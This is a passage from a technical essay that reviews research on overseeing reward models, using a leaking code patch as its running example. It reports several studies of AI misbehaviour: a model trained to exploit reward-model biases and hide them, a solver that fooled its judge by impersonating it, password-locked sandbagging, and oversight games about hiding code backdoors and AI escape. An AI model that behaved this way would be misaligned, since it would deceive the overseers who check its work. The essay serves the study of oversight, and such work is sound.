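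Features may also miss some of the important computation. Marks assumed for the sake of argument that a sparse autoencoder captures all of it, but called this unrealistic.

### Several explanations for the same network

Even researchers who can run any experiment on a network may find several explanations that pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for a nearly exhaustive search.

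They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behavior on their own, and found 85 that worked perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two methods of computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether the first input alone is 1 or the second alone is 1. For each method, they searched for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. They tested this by setting those neurons to the values they would have on another input and checking whether the output changed as the method predicted. Both methods passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

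When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network they tested had exactly one interpretation. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, so harder tasks may reduce the problem. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the interpretations to one.

Méloux and colleagues reply that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behavior and allows people to control it. This is reasonable for XOR, where every explanation gives the same answer on all possible inputs, but the company's explanations might differ on memory patches. If two of them both imply that the reward model will choose patch A, the company does not need to decide between them. If one implies patch A and the other patch B, even a perfect fit to the checkable comparisons does not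 show which is right, and this is the problem that internal evidence was supposed to resolve. The company should therefore keep several explanations that pass its tests and look for comparisons on which they disagree, rather than stop at the first one that passes.

Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks and accept that large language models may behave differently, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

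### Whether different mechanisms can always be told apart

A deeper worry is that two networks, or one network on two inputs, might reach the same output for different reasons that no practical method can distinguish. Christiano discusses this possibility in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). His best example comes from testing whether a number is prime.

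The Fermat test picks a random number a smaller than n, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. For n = 7 and a = 2, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes. For n = 9, 2⁹ is 512, which leaves 8, so 9 fails. Every prime passes for every a, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, because of numerical coincidences among their factors. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

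The test works very well on random numbers. Below 10,000, 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers pass for every a, so a number that passes is prime 99.4% of the time. But a search for multiples of 7 above 7 that pass returns only Carmichael numbers, such as 1,729. Optimizing patches against a reward model can make rare flaws common in the same way.

Someone who understood every step of the Fermat test still could not tell 561 from a prime by running it. A better test also computes 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561. The square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1. If n is prime, only numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or n − 1 have squares that do this, so 561 is composite. But mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found efficient tests without this weakness, and training might likewise find a good scoring method without finding any way to detect its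 exceptions. Christiano concludes that if no efficient method can recognize sensor tampering, interpretability cannot help, however well people understand the model.

He had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that nobody knows how to distinguish efficiently, but he guessed there was only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. He thinks such problems may still be manageable in practice for a long time. If the company's reward model had mechanisms that couldn't be distinguished, it would have no internal signal separating leaking patches from safe ones, and the company would do better to spend its money running the patches under heavy load than studying activations.

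### Explaining even very small networks

Interpretation runs into practical limits long before this theoretical one. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters. The next largest network they spent substantial effort on has 432 parameters, and they have not succeeded in understanding it to the same degree.

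ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its structure, without extrapolating from sampled inputs. It measures the quality of an explanation by the surprise that remains, counted in bits. For a 10-parameter network that orders two numbers, the researchers checked 14 facts about the signs and sizes of the weights, four comparisons between coefficients, and two near-equalities, each accurate to about 1 part in 2,000. The facts and comparisons count for one bit each and the near-equalities for 11 bits each, for a total of 40 bits. That is plausibly as much as training had to put into the network, which would leave nothing important unexplained. The error rate estimated from the explanation is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

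The 432-parameter network handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers worked out the approximate roles of five of its 16 hidden neurons. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. The researchers used the same idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, but they could not match most of the trained network's other neurons, which have dense connections, to the handmade version. A reward model with 8 billion parameters is more than 18 million times larger than the trained network.

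The company can find a bad feature without an explanation that meets that standard, because finding a fault requires only one correct explanation. Marks and colleagues, for example, improved a network with 70 million parameters by understanding 67 features. Ruling out faults is harder because it requires an account of everything that could affect the score. There is also no exact definition of "what the developers want", as there is of the right answer in ARC's tasks.

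The company can at least measure how much its explanation leaves out. It could run the reward model with only the labeled features, discarding the rest of the activations, and count how many picks change. This test doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it can include the memory patches. If 12% of the picks on memory patches change, the labeled features cannot account for the original scores in those comparisons, even if they reproduce every pick on date functions.

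## Reading out what a model knows when its outputs cannot be checked

A reward model may contain the information that patch A leaks data and still give patch A the higher score. The company could look for this by training a probe on the reward model's activations to detect faulty patches, using patches whose faults its reviewers can confirm, and then running the probe on the memory patches. If the probe classifies patch A as faulty and patch B as sound, but the reward model gives patch A the higher score, that is evidence that the reward model does not follow the intended rule. The company could run this test without explaining how the network computes its scores.

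The inference holds only if the network's activations carry information about the leak in a form that some tool, such as a probe, can extract. The tool must also track that information and not something that usually accompanies it, such as unusual code. The unsupervised probes that picked up a character's opinion instead of the quality of a film review failed this second condition.

| Readout for patch A | Score favors | Possible explanations |
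|---|---|---|
| Faulty | A | The reward model follows the approval rule, or the readout responds to a correlate |
| Faulty | B | The reward model follows the intended rule |
| Sound | A | The network does not know about the leak, or the readout itself tracks approval |
| Sound | B | The score depends on something the readout misses |

The third row is the most dangerous for the company, because the readout and the score agree and both are wrong. A gap between the two can be harmless, since a patch with a small fault may still be the better of two. The company should therefore compare patches that are nearly identical except that one has a serious fault.

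### Probes on "quirky" models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained models to give answers that sometimes differ from what they know. It fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 models. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

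The experiment closest to the company's problem had four steps:

1. Sort the questions by difficulty and keep the easiest and hardest quarters.
2. Train a probe on the model's activations for Alice's easy questions.
3. Apply the probe to Bob's hard questions, where the model had learned to answer wrongly.
4. Compare the result with a floor and a ceiling. The floor was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

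The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. When only the name changed and the difficulty stayed the same, the best method recovered 89%.

In step 2, the right answer and the model's own answer are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either. Mallen and colleagues point out this ambiguity, which is a small version of the company's problem. In Bob's prompts, probes on the middle layers usually kept predicting the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to predicting the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer whose probe achieves 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. A developer can apply this rule without labels for the hard questions. The rule suggests that the layers just before a reward model's score are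 a poor place to probe.

Mallen and colleagues could also confirm that the models still encoded the right answers in Bob's prompts. A probe trained directly on labels for those answers reached 0.862, almost the same as in Alice's prompts (0.867). The company cannot run this check because it has no such labels for its memory patches.

They also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without identifying the correct ones. They recorded the probe outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for each new question were from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. The method works because the model does something different when it sees Bob's name. A reward model that follows the approval rule on both date functions and memory patches might show no such change.

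The paper ends with a proposal very close to the company's plan. Developers would train a vulnerability classifier on code they can confidently judge, then use it on code that is harder to judge. Mallen and colleagues did not test this.

### When every measurement looks good

Patch A passes every check its reviewers have time to run. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying similar cases. Each example has an outcome that matters and several measurements of it. In a trusted set of simple examples, the measurements always match the outcome. In the untrusted set, some examples are fake positives, where every measurement is positive but the outcome did not happen. A detector can learn from the measurements but not from the true outcomes in the untrusted set. The benchmark scores a detector by its AUROC at ranking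 real positives above fake ones.

In the dataset most like code review, the measurements are the results of 5 to 10 tests. A function that should add two numbers might return twice the first number, which passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The trusted set contains only functions of four lines or fewer.

One of the detectors assumes that failed tampering attempts leave mixed results. It trains a probe to recognize untrusted examples whose measurements disagree, then checks whether fake positives look similar. The company could do the same with patches that pass their tests but trigger a warning from a memory-analysis tool.

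| Dataset | Result |
|---|---|
| Code that may steal a diamond from a vault and disable the sensors | Four techniques beat simple baselines, but the paper's text and summary table disagree about how close they came to the ceiling |
| Stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor | The probe for mixed results did best but was far from perfect, and some probes trained on the trusted set did worse than guessing |
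| Rule-based edits to a text | Some probes beat the baselines but stayed below the ceiling |
| Correctness of functions | No technique made significant progress, and simple baselines beat the probes |

The last row is the most relevant to patches, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The network had 2 billion parameters and was poor at predicting whether a function was correct or would pass its tests. Roger and colleagues attribute the low scores to this weakness, and a probe cannot read out knowledge that the network lacks. They also included the tests in the prompt, which they call very unrealistic.

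### A blind audit and attempts to elicit honesty

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind audit, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They further trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it did so. Tests outside the training material suggested that it had learned a general tendency to please reward models.

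Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. With only four teams, the result cannot show how much the weights helped and how much the data did. The data were unusually revealing because they included documents that openly described the biases. The company's training data, by contrast, contain only its reviewers' choices.

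Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used the audited model as one of five test cases in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. The other four were Claude Sonnet 3.7 or versions of it fine-tuned to conceal something. The researchers counted a statement as a lie if the model that made it believed it was false. To imitate a situation where developers cannot check the answers, they allowed no labels from the test cases.

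The models answered honestly 27% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. On the audited model, fine-tuning alone reached 36%, compared with 10% for prompting. Asking a model to classify its own statements detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best method reached 0.88. Wang and colleagues dropped truth probes after poor early results on two cases, although probes had worked well on the quirky models.

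Their experiments also show how hard it can be to establish that a model knows something. In one case, Claude answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt was neutral but wrongly when the user seemed to intend harm, so it clearly had the knowledge. In another, they trained a model to solve math problems badly unless the prompt contained a password. When this model continued the conversation in the user's voice, the simulated user pointed out the mistake in 77% of wrong solutions but also found fault with 40% of correct ones. Wang and colleagues call their evidence of this model's knowledge significant but not definitive.

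### Training a model to review its own answers

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a second "honest persona" into a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter is off while the model writes its response. It is then turned on, and the persona reviews the response and ends with a verdict of pass or fail.

Dietz and colleagues were concerned that the persona would learn to imitate an outside reviewer, as the human simulator does. They therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the training reviews using extra information: the model's responses to a neutral prompt and to a prompt that encouraged a particular fault. This makes imitating an ordinary reader less useful, but the persona could still learn to predict a better-informed reviewer. They accept that some reliance on shortcuts is unavoidable.

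The reported accuracy of 96% comes from a public replica of the audited model, built on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Half of the test responses exploited one of the invented biases:

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses detected | Clean responses passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model without the persona | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3, reading the text only | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
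| Audited model with the persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract compares the 96% with a baseline of nearly 0%, but that baseline counts only the exploiting responses. On the same measure as the 96%, the baseline is 50%. A model with no inside access scores 72.2%, so the fairest estimate of the gain is about 24 percentage points. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported results for the best of two to four wordings of the instruction.

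Even that gain may come from the model rereading its finished text, rather than from reading what it was computing as it wrote. The audited model had learned the list of biases during training, so with the persona switched on, it could recognize chocolate in a recipe by rereading it. For patch A, rereading would help only if the network could recognize a premature release of memory.

The equal mix of clean and exploiting responses also makes the method's flags look more reliable than they would be in everyday use. If only 1% of responses exploited a bias, about 17% of flagged responses would be real cases at the same error rates. The persona also did badly at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, which would leave the persona nothing to report.

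### Training a model to describe its own habits

The persona reviews one response at a time. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get a model to describe its general habits. They fine-tuned several hundred copies of a language model, each to have a known behavior, such as downplaying fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained one adapter that makes any of the copies state its behavior when asked, and applied it to models they had not used in training.

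AuditBench, their main test, contains 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were trained not to reveal them. An AI investigator makes ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any guess is right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The replica of the audited model revealed 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never revealed its central objective of pleasing reward models.

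When a model has none of the kinds of behavior the adapter was trained on, the adapter often reports behaviors that the model doesn't have. It also works less well on behaviors that were present before its training began. Shenoy and colleagues tested this for two behaviors, comparing models that acquired the behavior afterward with models that already had it. The rate of correct reports fell from 22% to 8% for one behavior and from 26% to 10% for the other. This matters for reward models because some of their biases probably come from the language models they were built from.

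### Answering questions from activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples, which included questions about instructions the target model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the words before or after a passage. They trained the oracle only on the original model's activations, but then used it on fine-tuned versions of that model.

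Several of their tests involve models that keep secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had trained a model to hint at a secret word without stating it, and recovered the word both with and without access to the model's internals (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). On 20 models of this kind, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow a hidden encoded instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. For one of the three kinds of secret tested, a method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle.

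Whether a model seems to know a fact can depend on how the question is asked. Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 fictional people, such as a favorite food. The models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these facts correctly, but did little better than guessing on yes-or-no versions. The oracles for openly available models named the right facts about 14% of the time when given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. A failed readout could therefore mean that the oracle is weak or that the model holds the fact in a form that only some questions bring out.

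Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little basis for doing so. Their test models also differ from the original in only a few narrow ways, unlike a model that has gone through full commercial training.

### From language models to reward models

These experiments all used language models that write text or answer questions. The evidence on reward models, such as the safety features that Shi and colleagues found, is about what influences their scores. It does not show whether a reward model represents faults that do not affect its score.

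Some of the findings probably carry over, because a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. The quirky models still represented the right answers in prompts where training had taught them wrong ones, so a reward model may retain what it learned about memory errors during pretraining, even after training on reviewers' verdicts. But the quirky models also received correct answers in Alice's prompts throughout their fine-tuning. A reward model trained only on approval has no comparable source of correct answers, so it might lose some of this knowledge or stop using it.

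The tools differ in how easily the company could use them:

| Tool | What it needs from the reward model | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations | Choosing a layer where it does not simply copy the score |
| Activation oracle | Activations | Confident wrong guesses |
| Honest persona | The ability to write text | Most reward models return only a number |
| Introspection adapter | The ability to write text, and many copies with known rules | Nobody can label copies by how they score patches that cannot be checked |

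The company could get text by using a language model, which can answer questions, as its judge. It could also reconnect the part of the original language model that predicts words, though fine-tuning may have made the answers unreliable.

Reward models may be easier to read than the models in these tests because nobody trains them to hide what they know. But they may also be harder to read. Fine-tuning concentrates a planted secret in a few habits, which can leave conspicuous traces. Karvonen and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into some of their training data for this reason. A reward model's approval rule might instead be spread thinly over everything the model learned. The published success rates of 75% and 96% are therefore poor estimates of how often the company would detect a gap in its own reward model.

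An audit of the trained language model could also suggest rival rules to test. If the company trains a coding model on its reward model's scores, an adapter could make the coding model list its habits. But the audited model learned its behavior from documents that named the biases, and a model that picked up a habit from scores alone may be unable to describe it.

### Checking the readout itself

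Tests of a readout, like transfer tests, depend on answers that someone already knows. Marks and colleagues invented the biases, Shenoy and colleagues chose the habits, and Mallen and colleagues used questions with known answers.

The company would feel the lack of such answers when it counts gaps. Suppose the reward model picks the wrong patch in a share s of the memory comparisons, the readout is wrong in a share e, and their errors are independent. Then

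share of comparisons with a gap = s × (1 − e) + (1 − s) × e.

The company can count gaps without any right answers, but it needs e to interpret them:

| Rule the reward model follows | Its error rate, s | Readout's error rate, e | Comparisons with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2% | 5% | 6.8% |
| Approval | 20% | 5% | 23.0% |
| Intended | 2% | 30% | 30.8% |
| Approval | 20% | 18% | 30.8% |

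If the company knew that the readout was wrong 5% of the time, it could easily tell which of the two rules the reward model follows by counting gaps. If it knew only that the error rate was below a third, a gap in 30.8% of comparisons would be consistent with either rule. An error rate of 5% on date functions does not show that the rate is also 5% on memory patches. If the readout tracked approval, a reward model that follows the approval rule would produce no gaps.

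Mallen and colleagues defend readout methods on the ground that a readout does not need to be very accurate, as long as it makes different mistakes from the company's other sources. If the reward model and the readout are each wrong on 20% of memory comparisons, independently, they agree on 68% of them and are both wrong on 4%. The company could accept the picks they agree on, about 6% of which would be wrong, and send the rest to specialists. But if both follow the reviewers' opinion, they make the same mistakes, and 20% of the accepted picks are still wrong. The company can measure this overlap only on comparisons its specialists can settle.

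The specialists could measure the reward model's error rate on those comparisons directly, so the readout is most useful for choosing which ones to examine. In the second row of the table, the score is wrong in about 83% of the comparisons with a gap. Specialists who examined only those would find errors about four times as often as they would by choosing comparisons at random, which would save a lot of time when each comparison takes a week.

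A readout can also help people answer a question they could not answer without it. Reviewers might never notice the leak in patch A, but could confirm it in an hour if an oracle identified the line that releases the memory and the later line that still reads it. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption about confessions, which are clearly useful to an auditor who can follow them up. The oracle could be wrong most of the time and still be useful, provided that reviewers can check its claims quickly. A bare verdict of "faulty" does not help a reviewer in this way, and Karvonen and colleagues note that an oracle's answers do not expose the reasoning behind them.

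## Extending what evaluators can check

The company's reviewers could judge patch A if a tool pointed out the leak. A defender of testing can therefore reply that the limit on what evaluators can judge isn't fixed, and that the company should pay to extend it. Suppose assistance cuts the uncheckable share of comparisons from 30% to 6%, and a new audit still finds a 2% error rate on the checkable ones. The possible range for the overall error rate then narrows from 1.4–31.4% to 1.9–7.9%, whichever rule the reward model follows.

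### Critiques written by a model

A critic is a language model that reads an output and lists its faults. For patch A, it might point to the early release and the late read, so a reviewer has to check only those two lines. Critiques help with faults that are hard to find but easy to confirm, which probably include many memory leaks. They would help less in choosing between two patches that are each faster under a different workload, because no single line shows which is better.

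In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained LLM critics to comment on code written by models. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", but they sometimes invented bugs. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as critics alone and invented fewer.

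Such critics are now in routine use. Trębacz (2025) reported in a talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that a model reviews every internal code change at OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. These reactions are human judgments, so they measure approval more than accuracy. The reviewer did significantly better when it could read the whole codebase rather than only the changed lines. That matters for patch A because the code that reads the released block may be in a file the patch doesn't change.

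Relying on a critic adds the assumptions that the critic will recognize and report the fault and that the reviewer will check the report. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested both in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using models as judges. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer. In some runs, a critic then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right, and the researchers scored its judgments against known solutions. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

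| Stronger model / judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
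| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the same researchers instead emphasize that the judge must be above a threshold of capability. Either way, to measure whether its critic is better than its reviewers, the company needs patches whose faults somebody can confirm.

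People and models also notice different problems. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 code changes with human ones. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the reviewers' comments, but about 40% of the additional problems it raised were meaningful. This is a reason to use both, and not to read much into a critic finding no problems. A reviewer can confirm a reported leak in a line of code, but has no comparable way to confirm that the critic missed nothing.

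### Debate between models

Debate rewards a second model for pointing out faults that the first doesn't mention. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a judge decides which one wins. A model arguing for patch B would gain by pointing out the leak. If its opponent replied that a lock prevents the late read, the model could gain again by finding a path through the program that skips the lock. Debate could therefore help with faults that take several rounds of objection and reply to establish.

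Debate adds the assumption that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one in front of the judge being used. Theory supports debate when the debaters are ideal. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that a judge needs to inspect very little of a transcript to decide correctly, even on complex questions. Experimental results are less consistent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes in a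 weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate clearly helped these judges, but they were still wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the increase is not evidence of transfer.

Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges given human profiles were 78.5% accurate after debate and people were 70.1% accurate, but these final scores alone do not show which group gained more.

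Rhetoric can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side argued manipulatively, using fallacies, needless jargon, extra length, or wording that anchored readers on an early impression. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulative side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers used only four stories and kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six language models. Selecting manipulations this way probably inflates the estimate, but training debaters to win would also select for effective rhetoric.

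In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model soon learned to fool it, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge. The trained model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, a critic received whatever share of the reward the solver lost.

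| Training signal | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. More importantly for a company that cannot measure accuracy, performance stayed near its peak as training continued. This required limiting the length of critiques, because otherwise the critic learned to write very long ones and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, fooling the judge is the default outcome unless developers restrict the players.

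### Splitting a judgment into steps

Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate, told Quanta Magazine that it grew out of the more general idea of breaking a hard question into smaller ones that are easy to answer. Reviewers could replace "Is patch A safe?" with questions such as "Where does the program allocate the block?", "Which parts of the program read it?" and "Can any of them still be running when the block is released?" Each might take ten minutes to answer, so the method suits large patches whose parts are individually simple.

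Breaking a judgment into steps relies on reviewers answering nearly every step correctly. If a judgment has 20 steps and they get each one right 99% of the time, independently, all 20 answers are right only 82% of the time. The list of steps must also be complete. If nobody lists the background task that writes logs, every answer can be correct and the patch can still leak.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives a mathematical example of an incomplete list. A problem may be meant to test a piece of analysis, but a solver can find the number by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval. Every step is then valid, even though the solution leaves out the analysis. In the study, a checker of individual steps looked for such shortcuts, and only about 42% of its flags were correct.

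Evidence on training with steps is also mixed. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Lightman and colleagues found that feedback on intermediate steps worked significantly better than feedback on final results in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues only asked their solver to write its solutions in numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### Waiting for outcomes

The company could also ship a patch and see what happens. Waiting would settle many comparisons that no reviewer can judge, such as which of two patches is faster under next year's workload. This works only if failures become visible before they do too much harm and the company traces them to the right patch.

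These assumptions are demanding for patch A. Suppose the leak occurs once in 4 million requests and the service handles 1 million a day. Data reaches the wrong person about every four days. If one in 200 of those people reports it, the first report takes about 800 days on average. A test that sends 40 million artificial requests overnight should expose about ten leaks if it reproduces the rare timing and uses a tool that detects them. Artificial load can therefore replace about two years of waiting, but only for the kinds of failure someone thought to simulate.

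Good outcomes can also mislead. Kenton and colleagues note that a model can reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. Similarly, a faulty patch can run for a year without a leak because traffic never produced the timing that triggers it. If the company trains its reward model on logged failures, the reward model may learn to prefer patches whose failures nobody notices.

### Scoring assisted non-experts against experts

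Sandwiching experiments measure how much assistance extends what evaluators can judge. The name comes from the model's position between non-experts, who cannot do a task reliably, and experts, who can. The non-experts use the model and an oversight method, such as questioning or debate, to try to produce answers they have good reason to trust. The experts take no part until the end, when they score the answers.

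*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) ran the first such experiment, in which people answered hard questions after talking to an unreliable language model. According to *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024), they did better than the model alone or people without its help. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language, and measures how close their results come to those of expert supervision.

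The company could give its reviewers a critic and 60 memory comparisons that specialists have already settled. If the reviewers misjudge 12 alone and 3 with the critic, the critic has removed three quarters of their errors. The reviewers should also judge some comparisons without help once they use the critic routinely. *READY or Not* (2026) cites evidence that teams of people and AI do not reliably beat their stronger member, and warns that mandatory human review can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

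Sandwiching has the same limit as transfer tests, including those with weak models as supervisors, because both depend on someone knowing the right answers. If the specialists also approve patch A, the reviewers' mistake will count as a success.

### When the model gets further ahead

The company would like to know whether a method that works today will work on a much stronger coding model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this with games between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat oversight. They gave each model Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which

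P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R − S) / 400)),

where S is the overseer's rating in the game and R is its opponent's. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against the models' general ability, measured by a public leaderboard of chatbots. In debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat, which favors oversight. In a game about hiding backdoors in code, the attackers' ratings rose faster than the overseers'.

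They also calculated how well nested oversight would do. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage must succeed, so three stages that each work 90% of the time succeed together 73% of the time. For a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates with the best number of stages were:

| Game | Success of nested oversight |
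|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding a hidden role in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Detecting backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing a simulated AI escape | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random wins half the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks. The backdoor figure is the closest to the company's problem, but stronger attackers won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and those that worked were no harder to detect. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simple and that they only prompted the models to deceive. The models are also old. The general pattern is more useful than the percentages. Assistance that extends what evaluators can check far enough for one coding model may not do so for the next.

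### When the assistant makes the same mistakes

A model that assists reviewers is most useful when it notices what the reward model misses. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

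Two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 68% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. For questions with more options, Goel and colleagues also used the probabilities the models gave each option.

Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and this effect remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. The researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and could not show that it caused the higher scores.

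Suppose the reward model and the critic are each wrong on 20% of the memory comparisons. The share in which both are wrong, so that nothing alerts the reviewer, depends on how strongly their errors correlate:

| Correlation between their errors | Comparisons in which both are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% |
| 0.21 | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% |
| 1 | 20.0% |

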